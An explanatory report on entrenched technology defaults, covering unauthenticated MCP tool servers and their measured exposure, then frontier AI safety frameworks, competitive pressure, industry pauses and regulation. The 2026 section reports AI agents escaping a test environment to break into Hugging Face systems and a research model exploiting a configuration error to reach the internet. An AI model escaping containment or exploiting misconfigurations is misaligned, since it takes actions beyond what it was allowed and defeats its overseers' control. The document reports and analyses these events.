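Liebowitz and Margolis expected markets to work much like this, with someone who benefits from a better option paying to organize the switch. Hugging Face built the format and the conversion tool and helped arrange the audit, but only once sharing models had become a large business, more than twenty years after Python's developers first warned about pickle.

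### Code that comes with the model

The move to safetensors is still under way. In April 2026, Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) announced that the format would move to a neutral foundation and that PyTorch might use it to save models in future. PyTorch's standard load function has been able to open safetensors files directly since version 2.13, released in July 2026.

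Even if every developer used the new format, some models would still need code from their publishers. Software such as the transformers library includes the architectures of common models, but the publisher of an unusual design may supply a program that users have to run to use the model. The format of the weights does not protect users if that program is malicious. Supplied code is easier to inspect than instructions hidden in a pickle file, though few users are likely to read it. The format also does not protect against other routes into a computer, such as the unauthenticated tool servers that some AI systems connect to.

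PyTorch has also recently strengthened the default for a function that downloads a model's code from an online repository and runs it. According to the release notes in *pypi torch 2.11.0*, version 2.10 displayed a warning and went ahead by default, whereas version 2.11 requires the user to confirm first unless the repository is on a trusted list. A developer can still skip this step by declaring the repository trusted in advance.

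## The Model Context Protocol: tool servers without authentication

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets AI applications use outside tools, such as databases and calendars. Anthropic released it in November 2024. The first version had no login system, which did little harm while the servers that provide the tools ran on the user's own computer. Developers then began putting such servers on the internet, where anyone can try to connect. MCP has had a standard login method since March 2025, but servers do not have to use it. In 2026, researchers who scanned the internet found that about 40 per cent of live MCP servers let anyone use their tools.

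### How an AI application uses a tool

A language model only produces text, so the application around it has to fetch data and carry out actions. Under MCP, a developer puts these abilities in a separate program, the server. Suppose a shop wants an AI assistant to answer questions about deliveries:

1. The assistant's application asks the shop's server which tools it has. The server returns a list with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs.
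2. The application gives the list to the model along with the customer's question.
3. The model chooses a tool, say "find order", and supplies the order number.
4. The application sends this call to the server, which looks up the order and returns the result.
5. The model uses the result to write its answer.

According to its *Specification* (2024), the Model Context Protocol (MCP) was meant to be a standard way to connect language models with outside data and tools. A developer can write a server once and use it with any application that supports MCP, so each new application makes servers more useful. More servers in turn give developers more reason to support MCP in their applications. Kraishan (2026) notes in *Same Name, Different Server* that the major model providers have adopted the protocol.

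The list of tools is also useful to an intruder. Padilla (2026) points out in *Exposed by Design* that the list amounts to a machine-readable inventory of everything the server can do, and that the specification does not require a login to see it. If the server has no other protection, a stranger can read the list and then use the tools.

### From one computer to the internet

The first revision of MCP offered two ways to connect an application to a server. In the simpler one, called stdio, the application starts the server on the same computer and exchanges messages with it directly. Other computers cannot reach the server, and it runs with the permissions of the person who started it. A login would add little, because anyone able to start the server is already using that person's account.

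In the other arrangement, the server runs independently and accepts connections over HTTP, the protocol that web pages use. The maintainers saw that this was riskier. In their transport rules, they wrote, "Servers SHOULD implement proper authentication for all connections" (Model Context Protocol, 2024). They also told developers to make HTTP servers on their own computers unreachable from other machines.

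Putting a server online takes very little work. A developer might write a server that searches the company's customer records and test it on a laptop. Colleagues want to use it too, so the developer uploads the same code to a hosting platform. Padilla notes that popular platforms give each server a public web address and do not require a login. Anyone who finds the address can then search the records.

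In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a customer-records server that a company had meant for internal use but had mistakenly left without authentication. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

### What the specification requires

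Some ordinary words have fixed meanings in internet standards. "Must" marks a requirement, "should" marks a recommendation that people can depart from for a good reason, and "may" or "optional" leaves them free to choose. Accounts of MCP sometimes blur these distinctions.

In the first revision, dated 5 November 2024, Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) states that authentication and authorization "are not currently part of the core MCP specification". It says that the maintainers were considering ways to add them, and that clients and servers could agree on their own methods in the meantime.

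On 26 March 2025 the maintainers added a login system based on OAuth. OAuth is a widely used method for giving an application limited access to an account without giving it the password. In MCP it works roughly like this:

1. The application contacts the server, which refuses the request because it has no proof of permission.
2. The application finds the login service that the server uses and identifies itself there.
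3. The application opens a browser window, in which the user logs in and approves the access.
4. The login service gives the application a token, a string of characters that represents this permission.
5. The application sends the token with every request, and the server checks it each time.

However, the March rules from Model Context Protocol (2025) include the sentence "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations." A server that uses HTTP and supports authorization "SHOULD conform" to the OAuth rules. The sentence making authorization optional has remained in every revision since, from Model Context Protocol (2025) in June 2025 through Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) that November to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) in July 2026.

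| Revision | Authorization | New rules for those who support it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | Not in the specification | None |
| 26 March 2025 | Optional | Use OAuth; applications should be able to register with a login service automatically |
| 18 June 2025 | Optional | Servers must publish where to log in and reject tokens issued for other services |
| 25 November 2025 | Optional | Applications should identify themselves through a file on their own website; automatic registration stays for compatibility |
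| 28 July 2026 | Optional | Applications must check which login service sent a reply, if the reply names one; automatic registration is deprecated |

Each revision improved the login system for servers that have one, but none required other servers to add one. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) repeats the 2024 recommendation about "proper authentication" word for word, without making it a requirement. A company that puts its customer records on a server without a login is therefore ignoring a recommendation but not breaking any of MCP's authentication rules.

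Padilla correctly describes OAuth as optional. Anyone who implements MCP's own authorization system must base it on OAuth, but nobody has to implement that system. Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth as mandatory for HTTP servers from March 2025, which is true only of servers that implement MCP's own system.

### How many servers are open

Three studies from 2026 give very different figures, mainly because they counted different things.

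Zhou and colleagues looked for MCP servers on the public internet. They took 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices, sent each an opening MCP message and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. They checked 100 of these by hand, and 99 were MCP servers. Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 had no authentication, 2,312 used a fixed token or key that the operator gives to users, and 2,428 used OAuth.

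During July 2026, Padilla drew on eleven sources, including code-sharing sites and MCP directories, and confirmed 640 servers. He ran security tests on 414 of them and found that 91.8 per cent had no OAuth. A server without OAuth is not necessarily open to everyone, because it can check a fixed key instead.

Kraishan downloaded all 21,643 entries in the public MCP registry, a directory where developers publish servers, and scanned the source code of 14,353 for patterns that suggest security problems. He did not contact any servers. The scanner flagged 9.57 per cent as exposed to the network without authentication. Kraishan checked a sample of these warnings and judged 71 per cent correct, which lowers the estimate to about 6.8 per cent.

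| Study | What it examined | Share without OAuth | Share without any authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | 69.6% | 40.6% |
| Padilla | 414 of 640 live servers | 91.8% | Not comparable |
| Kraishan | Code of 14,353 registry entries | Not measured | About 6.8%, estimated from code |

Zhou and colleagues found that 69.6 per cent of servers lacked OAuth, while Padilla found 91.8 per cent. The remaining gap may come from which servers Padilla could test. He tested 414 of the 640 servers he confirmed, and about 380 of the 414 lacked OAuth. The share without OAuth among all 640 would be 59 per cent if every untested server used it and 95 per cent if none did. Zhou and colleagues' figure lies within this range, so the two results are compatible, although the researchers also searched in different places at different times.

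Kraishan's figure is much lower partly because the registry includes many servers that people install on their own computers. Nearly three-quarters of the version records list a package to install, while 36 per cent list a remote address. A local server that needs no login counts in the total but is not a problem. His scanner also cannot detect whether an operator has put a separate login in front of the server, or has switched off one that the code provides. Kraishan treats his corrected figures as lower bounds.

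Padilla also cites the internet-scanning company Censys, which counted more than 21,000 publicly accessible MCP endpoints by May 2026. Censys counted addresses that answered on the internet, while Kraishan's census, which happens to be about the same size, counted entries in a directory.

The 40.6 per cent from Zhou and colleagues is the best available estimate of how often a reachable server is open to strangers. It is a poor guide to how much harm results, because it counts a demonstration that adds two numbers the same as the server with 5,000 customer records. When the researchers examined a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data.

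But some open servers can do more than reveal data. On the servers he confirmed, Padilla found 687 tools that could run system commands and had no access controls. He also found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report, some of which exposed databases or a hosting provider's internal services.

### What a login does not fix

MCP servers that use OAuth can still be unsafe. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 such servers in detail and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. Many could leak sensitive information or let an attacker take over an account. The consequences can extend beyond the MCP server, because 81 of the 119 also connected to accounts on other services.

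These 119 are not a random sample of the 2,428 servers with OAuth. The researchers needed servers that let applications register automatically, and they excluded many that were duplicates, did not work or admitted only a company's own staff. Those company servers may be better protected than the ones tested. The result is still worrying, because the operators of the tested servers had at least tried to add a login.

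Automatic registration was a particular weak point, with related flaws on 96.6 per cent of the tested servers. An application normally has to be registered with the login service before it can use OAuth. A person can do this by hand for a handful of applications, but MCP has many applications and servers with no previous connection to each other, so the 2025 specification recommended letting applications register themselves. This made connecting easier but also let anyone register, including attackers.

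A login also protects the server from unknown users, but it doesn't show users whether the server is trustworthy. Among 8,900 registry entries with more than one version, Kraishan found 370 whose remote address had moved to a different host under the same name. A developer may have changed hosting companies, or a new owner may have redirected the users. When a server's address changes this way, MCP does not alert applications that already have it installed.

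### The case for a low barrier

The March 2025 text does not explain why authorization is optional, but its argument for automatic registration suggests a reason. The maintainers wrote that applications cannot know every server in advance and that "Manual registration would create friction for users". They wanted people to be able to connect to a new server without preparation, and a mandatory login would have made this harder for small projects.

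A server that provides weather forecasts or public documentation is meant for everybody, so adding a login would take developer time without protecting anything. Local servers don't need a login either. A rule requiring every MCP server to authenticate its users would be wrong for both kinds.

Padilla attributes MCP's unusually fast growth to how little effort it takes to offer an existing service through it. A protocol with stricter rules might have lost to one without them, and its better security would then have protected few people.

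These arguments support letting some developers run open servers, but not making open servers the default. The MCP libraries for building servers could refuse connections from the internet until the developer either sets up a login or declares the server public. The developer of a weather server would only have to add one line of code, while the developer of the customer-records server would have seen an error message before anyone could query the records. PyTorch made a similar change when it began restricting what model files can do by default.

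### Defaults in the libraries

Even a server on the user's own computer can be at risk if it uses HTTP, because a malicious website may be able to send it requests through the user's browser. Since its first revision, the specification has required servers to check where such requests come from, whereas its sentence about authentication is not a requirement.

Yet the MCP libraries for several programming languages left a protection against this attack off by default. The security company Mondoo lists the flaw in the Go library and a similar one in the Python library, and CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident center, lists it in the TypeScript library. All three entries concern local HTTP servers without authentication, which MCP's security advice already discouraged. A developer could have used one of these libraries without knowing that the requirement existed.

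The Go library now turns the protection on by default for the affected kind of server, so developers get it without reading the specification. Servers built with an older version stay exposed until somebody updates them.

Other developers have kept the weak setting. According to a vulnerability entry from the security company Rapid7, version 0.25.0 of one MCP server product added an option to restrict which hosts it accepts. The option accepts every host by default so that existing installations keep working, and the program displays a warning when it starts. The warning helps operators who read it, but those who ignore it have no more protection than before.

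### Twelve months' notice

Until 2026, MCP had no fixed procedure for retiring old features. In March 2025 the maintainers replaced the protocol's original way of connecting over HTTP, HTTP+SSE, with Streamable HTTP. They described HTTP+SSE as deprecated, meaning that people should stop using it, but set no date for removing it. Users asked when it would be removed, and the maintainers had no policy to refer them to. Sixteen months after the replacement was introduced, HTTP+SSE was still in the specification.

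The maintainers removed other features much faster. They added a way to send several requests together in March 2025 and removed it in the next revision that June, without a warning period. So developers could not tell whether an existing feature would last three months or indefinitely.

The July 2026 revision adopted a common rule. In the proposal behind it, Model Context Protocol explains how a feature leaves the specification:

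1. Somebody proposes deprecating it, gives a reason and describes what to use instead.
2. If the maintainers agree, the next revision marks the feature as deprecated, and a period of at least twelve months begins on the day that revision comes out.
3. During this period the main MCP libraries must label the feature as deprecated, and they should also warn developers whose programs use it.
4. Once the period is over, the maintainers may remove the feature from a new revision, but they don't have to.

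The maintainers chose a twelve-month minimum because it covers two of their planned six-month release cycles. Library developers can use the first cycle to support the replacement, and everyone who depends on the libraries can use the second to switch. The maintainers did not want a longer minimum because the field changes quickly. Large companies had also complained at a meeting in New York that supporting old versions forever was "corrosive tech debt".

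The commentator API Evangelist (2026) calls the policy "genuinely good", and it does let a hospital or bank that builds on MCP plan its updates. If features could vanish without warning, cautious organizations might refuse to install new versions and so miss security improvements.

The same notice period keeps weak features in use. The maintainers deprecated automatic registration on 28 July 2026, so under the normal rule it must stay in the specification until at least 28 July 2027. Zhou and colleagues found related flaws on nearly all the servers they tested. Server operators can fix many of these flaws before the feature is removed, but those who do nothing can keep using automatic registration for another year and still follow the specification.

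The maintainers can shorten the period to 90 days for an active security risk. They need a published security advisory or evidence of attacks, and there must be no way to reduce the risk while keeping the feature. The last condition excludes any feature that careful operators can configure safely, even if most operators are not careful.

Removing a feature from the specification may not end its use either. Libraries that support older revisions can keep the code, as the web's encryption libraries did with the export ciphers. The MCP maintainers cite the retirement of TLS 1.0 and 1.1 as a precedent for their policy.

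By July 2026, the maintainers had removed nothing under the new rule, according to the protocol's list of deprecated features (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They gave HTTP+SSE only three more months before it could be removed, because it had already been obsolete for over a year. Servers without authentication have no removal deadline because the maintainers have never deprecated them.

### Is optional authentication entrenched?

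Optional authentication fits most of the definition of an entrenched default when a remote server holds private data. Better protection exists, and the original reason for not requiring a login applied to servers on the user's own computer. That reason still holds for local servers and public information, so not requiring a login in those cases isn't a weak default.

There is no strong evidence of lock-in. An operator can require a key without waiting for the rest of the industry, as long as the applications that connect to the server can send one. About 59 per cent of the servers that Zhou and colleagues found had some form of authentication, so applications can evidently handle it.

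The maintainers are also still willing to make large changes. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 revision removed sessions and the opening handshake, which every earlier connection had used. The maintainers did not deprecate either feature first. When they announced the release candidate, they told operators that remote servers would become easier to run on several machines at once (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If they can break compatibility for that benefit, compatibility alone does not explain why authentication remains optional. It more likely remains optional because they still value easy connections and want to allow public servers.

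The protocol's maintainers have also shown how to tighten a rule gradually. The 2026 authorization rules recommend that login services identify themselves in their replies, so that an application can notice a reply from the wrong service. The maintainers expect to require this in a future revision and encourage developers to start now. They could give similar notice that servers holding private data will need authentication, though they would have to define which servers those are.

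The rapid turnover of servers should make such a change easier. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in his third round of measurements, 41.6 per cent had disappeared by the fourth, about three days later. He infers that developers put servers online quickly and without a security review. With this turnover, many of today's open servers will not need converting, because their replacements would get whatever default the libraries have by then. But the servers that vanish within days are probably mostly experiments, and a company's customer-records server may run unchanged for years.

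MCP shows early signs of the pattern seen in older technologies. In January 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) described the June 2025 revision as more widely implemented than the November revision, so improvements to the login rules reach users with a delay. The developers of the product in Rapid7's entry have already kept a weak setting to avoid disrupting existing users. As in Arthur's model, waiting makes a change harder, because requiring a login by default will disrupt more servers each year if MCP keeps growing.

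No study has yet measured the share of open servers twice with the same method, so it is unclear whether the problem is shrinking. A repeat of Zhou and colleagues' scan would help, especially if it separated new servers from old ones and demonstrations from servers with private data. If few new servers with private data were open, the default would be disappearing, even if old open servers remained. If new servers were open as often as old ones, the recommendation that has been in the specification since 2024 would not be enough.

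## Company safety commitments under competition

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy setting out the safeguards required when its strongest models have dangerous capabilities. A company that follows its policy strictly may lose business to a competitor with weaker safeguards. The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all take competitors' conduct into account. Anthropic had pledged to hold back models until it had adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Later that year, however, OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed training for safety reasons and called for industry-wide rules or standards.

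### How a framework works

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from a research group that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with such a policy, including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The policies differ in detail but follow roughly the same procedure:

1. The company defines a capability that could lead to severe harm. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
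2. It tests new models for that capability. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), the company also sets lower alert thresholds, which give it some warning before a model becomes dangerous.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards. These may include safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.
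4. Senior staff decide whether the safeguards are good enough to go ahead.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, so OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could create new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI needs safeguards while still developing it.

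In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In November, the company released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

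The thresholds can therefore affect who gets a model. But the company that wants to sell the model also decides whether the model has reached a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, criticizes DeepMind's policy for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.

### Why two careful companies might both become careless

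Suppose companies A and B compete for business worth 20. If their safeguards are equally strong or equally weak, they get 10 each. If only one has weak safeguards, it releases models sooner and refuses fewer requests, so it gets 15 and the other gets 5. Each company with weak safeguards also costs both of them 4 on average, because a serious accident would damage trust in the whole industry. The results are:

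| | B keeps strong safeguards | B weakens them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps strong safeguards | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 1, B gets 11 |
| A weakens them | A gets 11, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps strong safeguards, A gets 11 by weakening its own and 10 by keeping them strong. If B has weak safeguards, A gets 2 by weakening its own and 1 by keeping them strong. Either way, A does better by weakening its safeguards, and the same is true for B. So both weaken them and get 2 each, although they would get 10 each if both kept strong safeguards.

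An enforceable rule changes this. If a government fines any company 3 for weak safeguards, A gets only 8 if it alone weakens its safeguards and loses 1 if both companies do. Keeping strong safeguards is now better for A whatever B does. With these numbers, any fine above 1 is enough if violators always have to pay it. If inspectors catch only one violation in four, the fine has to exceed 4.

The companies may also be able to hold each other to strong safeguards without a government. Suppose the table gives monthly profits and B will weaken its safeguards as soon as it notices that A has done so. Over a year, A earns 120 by keeping its safeguards strong. If A weakens them secretly and B notices after ten months, A earns 11 a month for ten months and 2 a month for the other two, or 114 in total. Cheating is more profitable only if A can hide it for at least eleven months. This would change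 if a lead of a few months let A keep most of the market permanently, as some people in the industry fear.

The table leaves out harm to the public. If accidents harmed outsiders but cost the companies nothing, both companies would get 10 with weak safeguards, the same as with strong ones. Neither would have a financial reason to want the rule, even if the public badly needed it.

### What the policies say about competitors

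OpenAI's April 2025 policy lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The policy requires OpenAI to first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the competitor's.

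This clause could discourage a competitor from weakening its safeguards, as B's threat does in the example. It could also allow standards to fall in steps. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a competitor releases a similar model with safeguards rated 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the competitor. The condition about overall risk should prevent a large drop, but it offers the least protection when the competitor's model is already helping people do harm, because a second model may add little to the overall risk.

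Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes this reasoning explicit in its policy. When deciding whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers have protected them. If similar models have few safeguards, it reasons, the "marginal risk" of releasing its own is probably low. It may also judge its protection against model theft adequate if that protection at least matches what others use for similar models. Unlike OpenAI, it does not promise to publicly acknowledge using these comparisons.

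Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single decision, but it can lock in weak safeguards when every developer relies on it. Suppose 100 people want help with a cyberattack, and either of two weakly protected models would be enough for all of them. If only one developer strengthens its safeguards, all 100 use the other model, but if both do, none of them gets help. Each developer can correctly say that its own weak safeguards make no difference as long as the other's stay weak. A similar problem arises with medical devices that companies only have to compare with an existing product. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its policy that some safeguards will protect society effectively only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection.

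In February 2026, Anthropic replaced an unconditional safety commitment with conditional ones. Its October 2024 policy had maintained a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead separates the safeguards the company plans to adopt regardless of what others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

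The current version, from July 2026, contains two commitments to delay a model if necessary. Both concern "highly capable" models, broadly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or help to double the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
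- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a similarly strong argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor has weak safeguards. A company would feel the most pressure to cut corners in that situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but neither statement obliges it to pause.

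| Policy | When competitors matter | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | One releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements, under four conditions |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Similar public models have few safeguards | The company may count the added risk of its own release as low |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None is close, or all those at the frontier have strong safety measures | Anthropic must delay a highly capable model if its safeguards fall short |

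### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's main reason was the problem shown in the payoff table. It wrote that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

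The trouble with this reasoning is that every company can use it. If A and B each weaken their safeguards because they expect the other to, both expectations will come true. The argument is more convincing if at least one competitor would keep its safeguards weak whatever the others did, because a pledge by the careful company then cannot lead to every company having strong safeguards.

Another reason concerned the policy's thresholds. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, explains that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Such an incentive is more dangerous when the tests are unclear. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research,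 but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway.

Version 3.0 also added regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, which Anthropic (2026) presented as a way to make its decisions more transparent. If a company can admit that a model is dangerous without having to stop work, it may be more honest about the danger, but the admission then puts less pressure on it to stop.

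The old pledge was also weaker than many people believed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who had pushed for the change, notes that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The writer accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

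### The pauses of 2026

Competition does not always push safeguards down, as OpenAI has slowed its own work more than once. In July 2026, its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused some frontier training and moved resources towards safety. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework and introduced new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent.

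In September 2026 an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI used teams of AI agents to try to break out of its restricted systems, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. That November, the company acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slow releases.

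These pauses show that OpenAI will accept some delay, but they followed incidents that had already embarrassed it. An accident makes weak safeguards look more harmful to the company itself, so even a purely self-interested developer might pause after one. The pauses are therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do about a danger that had not yet caused any trouble.

Anthropic's most recent delay is better evidence on this point. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining, the first large stage of training a model, in November, but moved the start to January. It wanted the extra time, six weeks or more, to work on the next model's alignment and protect its weights better. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that leading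 US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay is almost half of it.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when the work is good enough to continue. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Its share price rose about 7 per cent on the day the delay made headlines, though index funds were also buying that day. Still, Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences, and the post accepts that something was probably delayed. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors.

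Amodei argues that a careful company can also improve its competitors' behavior. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the payoff example, if a better reputation moves business and talent worth 2 from a company with weak safeguards to one with strong safeguards, a company that weakens its safeguards alone gets 9 instead of 11. That is less than the 10 it gets by keeping them strong. If its competitor has weak safeguards, the company gets 3 by keeping its own strong and 2 by weakening them. A fairly small reward for safety can therefore stop the race to the bottom in this example, though nobody has measured how large the reward is in reality.

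The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic, by competing at the frontier, also encourages others to build powerful AI faster. He considers even its best practices badly inadequate. If he is right, companies could copy one another's safeguards and all still be unsafe.

### Calls for common rules

Both companies now want more than voluntary restraint. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes Amodei's November essay as a sequel to one from September that called for slower AI development. According to the blog Tech Trenches, Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, with exemptions for safety, security and alignment research. The Tech Trenches blogger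 doubts that outsiders could tell exempt work from other work.

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. It complained that it has to make safety decisions without knowing its competitors' standards, and said that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

These requests fit the preferences in the payoff table, where each company would accept a rule that binds both but does badly if it alone is careful. They don't prove that the companies want strict rules. A large company may also support requirements that smaller competitors would struggle to afford. To address this, Anthropic recommends in its policy that regulators try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

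Common rules also need outside checks, or companies will suspect one another of cheating. In November, OpenAI began a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire examine its models and safeguards from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). In an earlier pilot review, METR and the research group Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

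### When competitors may agree on safety

Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree on common safeguards, even if those safeguards would make them better off, because competitors who promise to hold back a product may be trying to protect their profits.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict competition. It allows an exemption for agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, provided they give consumers a fair share of the benefit, include only indispensable restrictions, and leave substantial competition in place.

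Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, examined how competition law might apply to Amodei's proposal that leading developers coordinate on safety. He thinks coordination could break the law if it restricts innovation or puts new competitors at a disadvantage. But he distinguishes cooperation on safety from agreements meant to limit output or protect established companies. He concludes that carefully structured discussions of common safety standards may be lawful if they do not stop others from entering the market or growing.

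Five developers might publish a test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and agree not to release any model that fails it. A new company could run the same test and compete on equal terms. An agreement to release only one model a year each would be much harder to defend, because it would leave customers with fewer products to choose from even if the extra models were safe. A joint pause in training falls between these examples. It could give everyone time to fix a security problem, but it would also limit what the companies produce.

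US law raises a similar problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually judge agreements by their effect on competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price for work, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because competitors cannot justify such a rule by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous could face the same objection. They would have a better case for a shared technical standard that left them free to compete in other ways.

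Companies might forgo even a lawful agreement if their lawyers cannot be sure that a court will accept it. One commitment in Anthropic's policy is also hard to apply in practice because it depends on strong evidence about every leading competitor's safeguards. Collecting that evidence directly could mean exchanging confidential plans, which competition authorities also watch closely. Independent assessors could confirm that a safeguard works without passing one company's plans to another.

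Legislation avoids most of these problems because companies can obey a law without making an agreement with one another. US courts also generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a law. This may be one reason companies that cannot easily agree to slow down together ask Congress to require it.

### The White House accord and Illinois's audit law

The US government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. In September 2026 President Trump announced that leading technology executives had accepted a "morally binding" accord. Their companies promised internal controls to keep AI models operating as intended, and independent auditors to check them. Adjei's opinion piece *Trump is trusting Big Tech to protect us from AI disasters* notes that each company appoints its own auditors, its own board reviews their findings, and the accord sets no penalty for failing to comply.

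The accord therefore leaves the payoffs in the example almost unchanged. A company that breaks its promise may lose some public trust but pays no fine. Even a company that keeps its promise could choose a lenient auditor, and would have more reason to if its competitors had. The accord may still help if auditors publish enough for customers and employees to compare companies, because companies would then gain more from being safe.

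Illinois requires audits by law, while under the accord companies only promise to do them. A state law can also affect customers elsewhere. Like the small software companies that could not afford separate export versions, an AI developer that has to audit its safeguards for Illinois might find it easier to use them everywhere.

The minimum set by the accord or by a legal audit requirement could become the norm if companies under commercial pressure stop doing anything more. The accord's minimum could be very low, because a company could satisfy it with a narrow audit and present the result as proof of safety. A legally required audit prevents this only if the auditor is independent, must examine the safeguards that matter, and can report failures, and if those failures have consequences. If the law requires only that an audit take place, companies may learn to pass it without becoming safer.

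For now, some companies go beyond the legal minimum. OpenAI has published a separate document explaining how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go further. Companies can abandon such practices more easily than legal duties, as Anthropic's rewrite showed.

Congress could also decide whether states can set stricter rules than the federal government. Amodei wants federal AI legislation to set a floor and opposes a broad ban on state rules. Under a federal floor, Illinois could keep a stricter audit requirement. If Congress instead overrode state laws, no state could require more than the federal minimum.

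## The EU AI Act: existing systems, late standards and fixed thresholds

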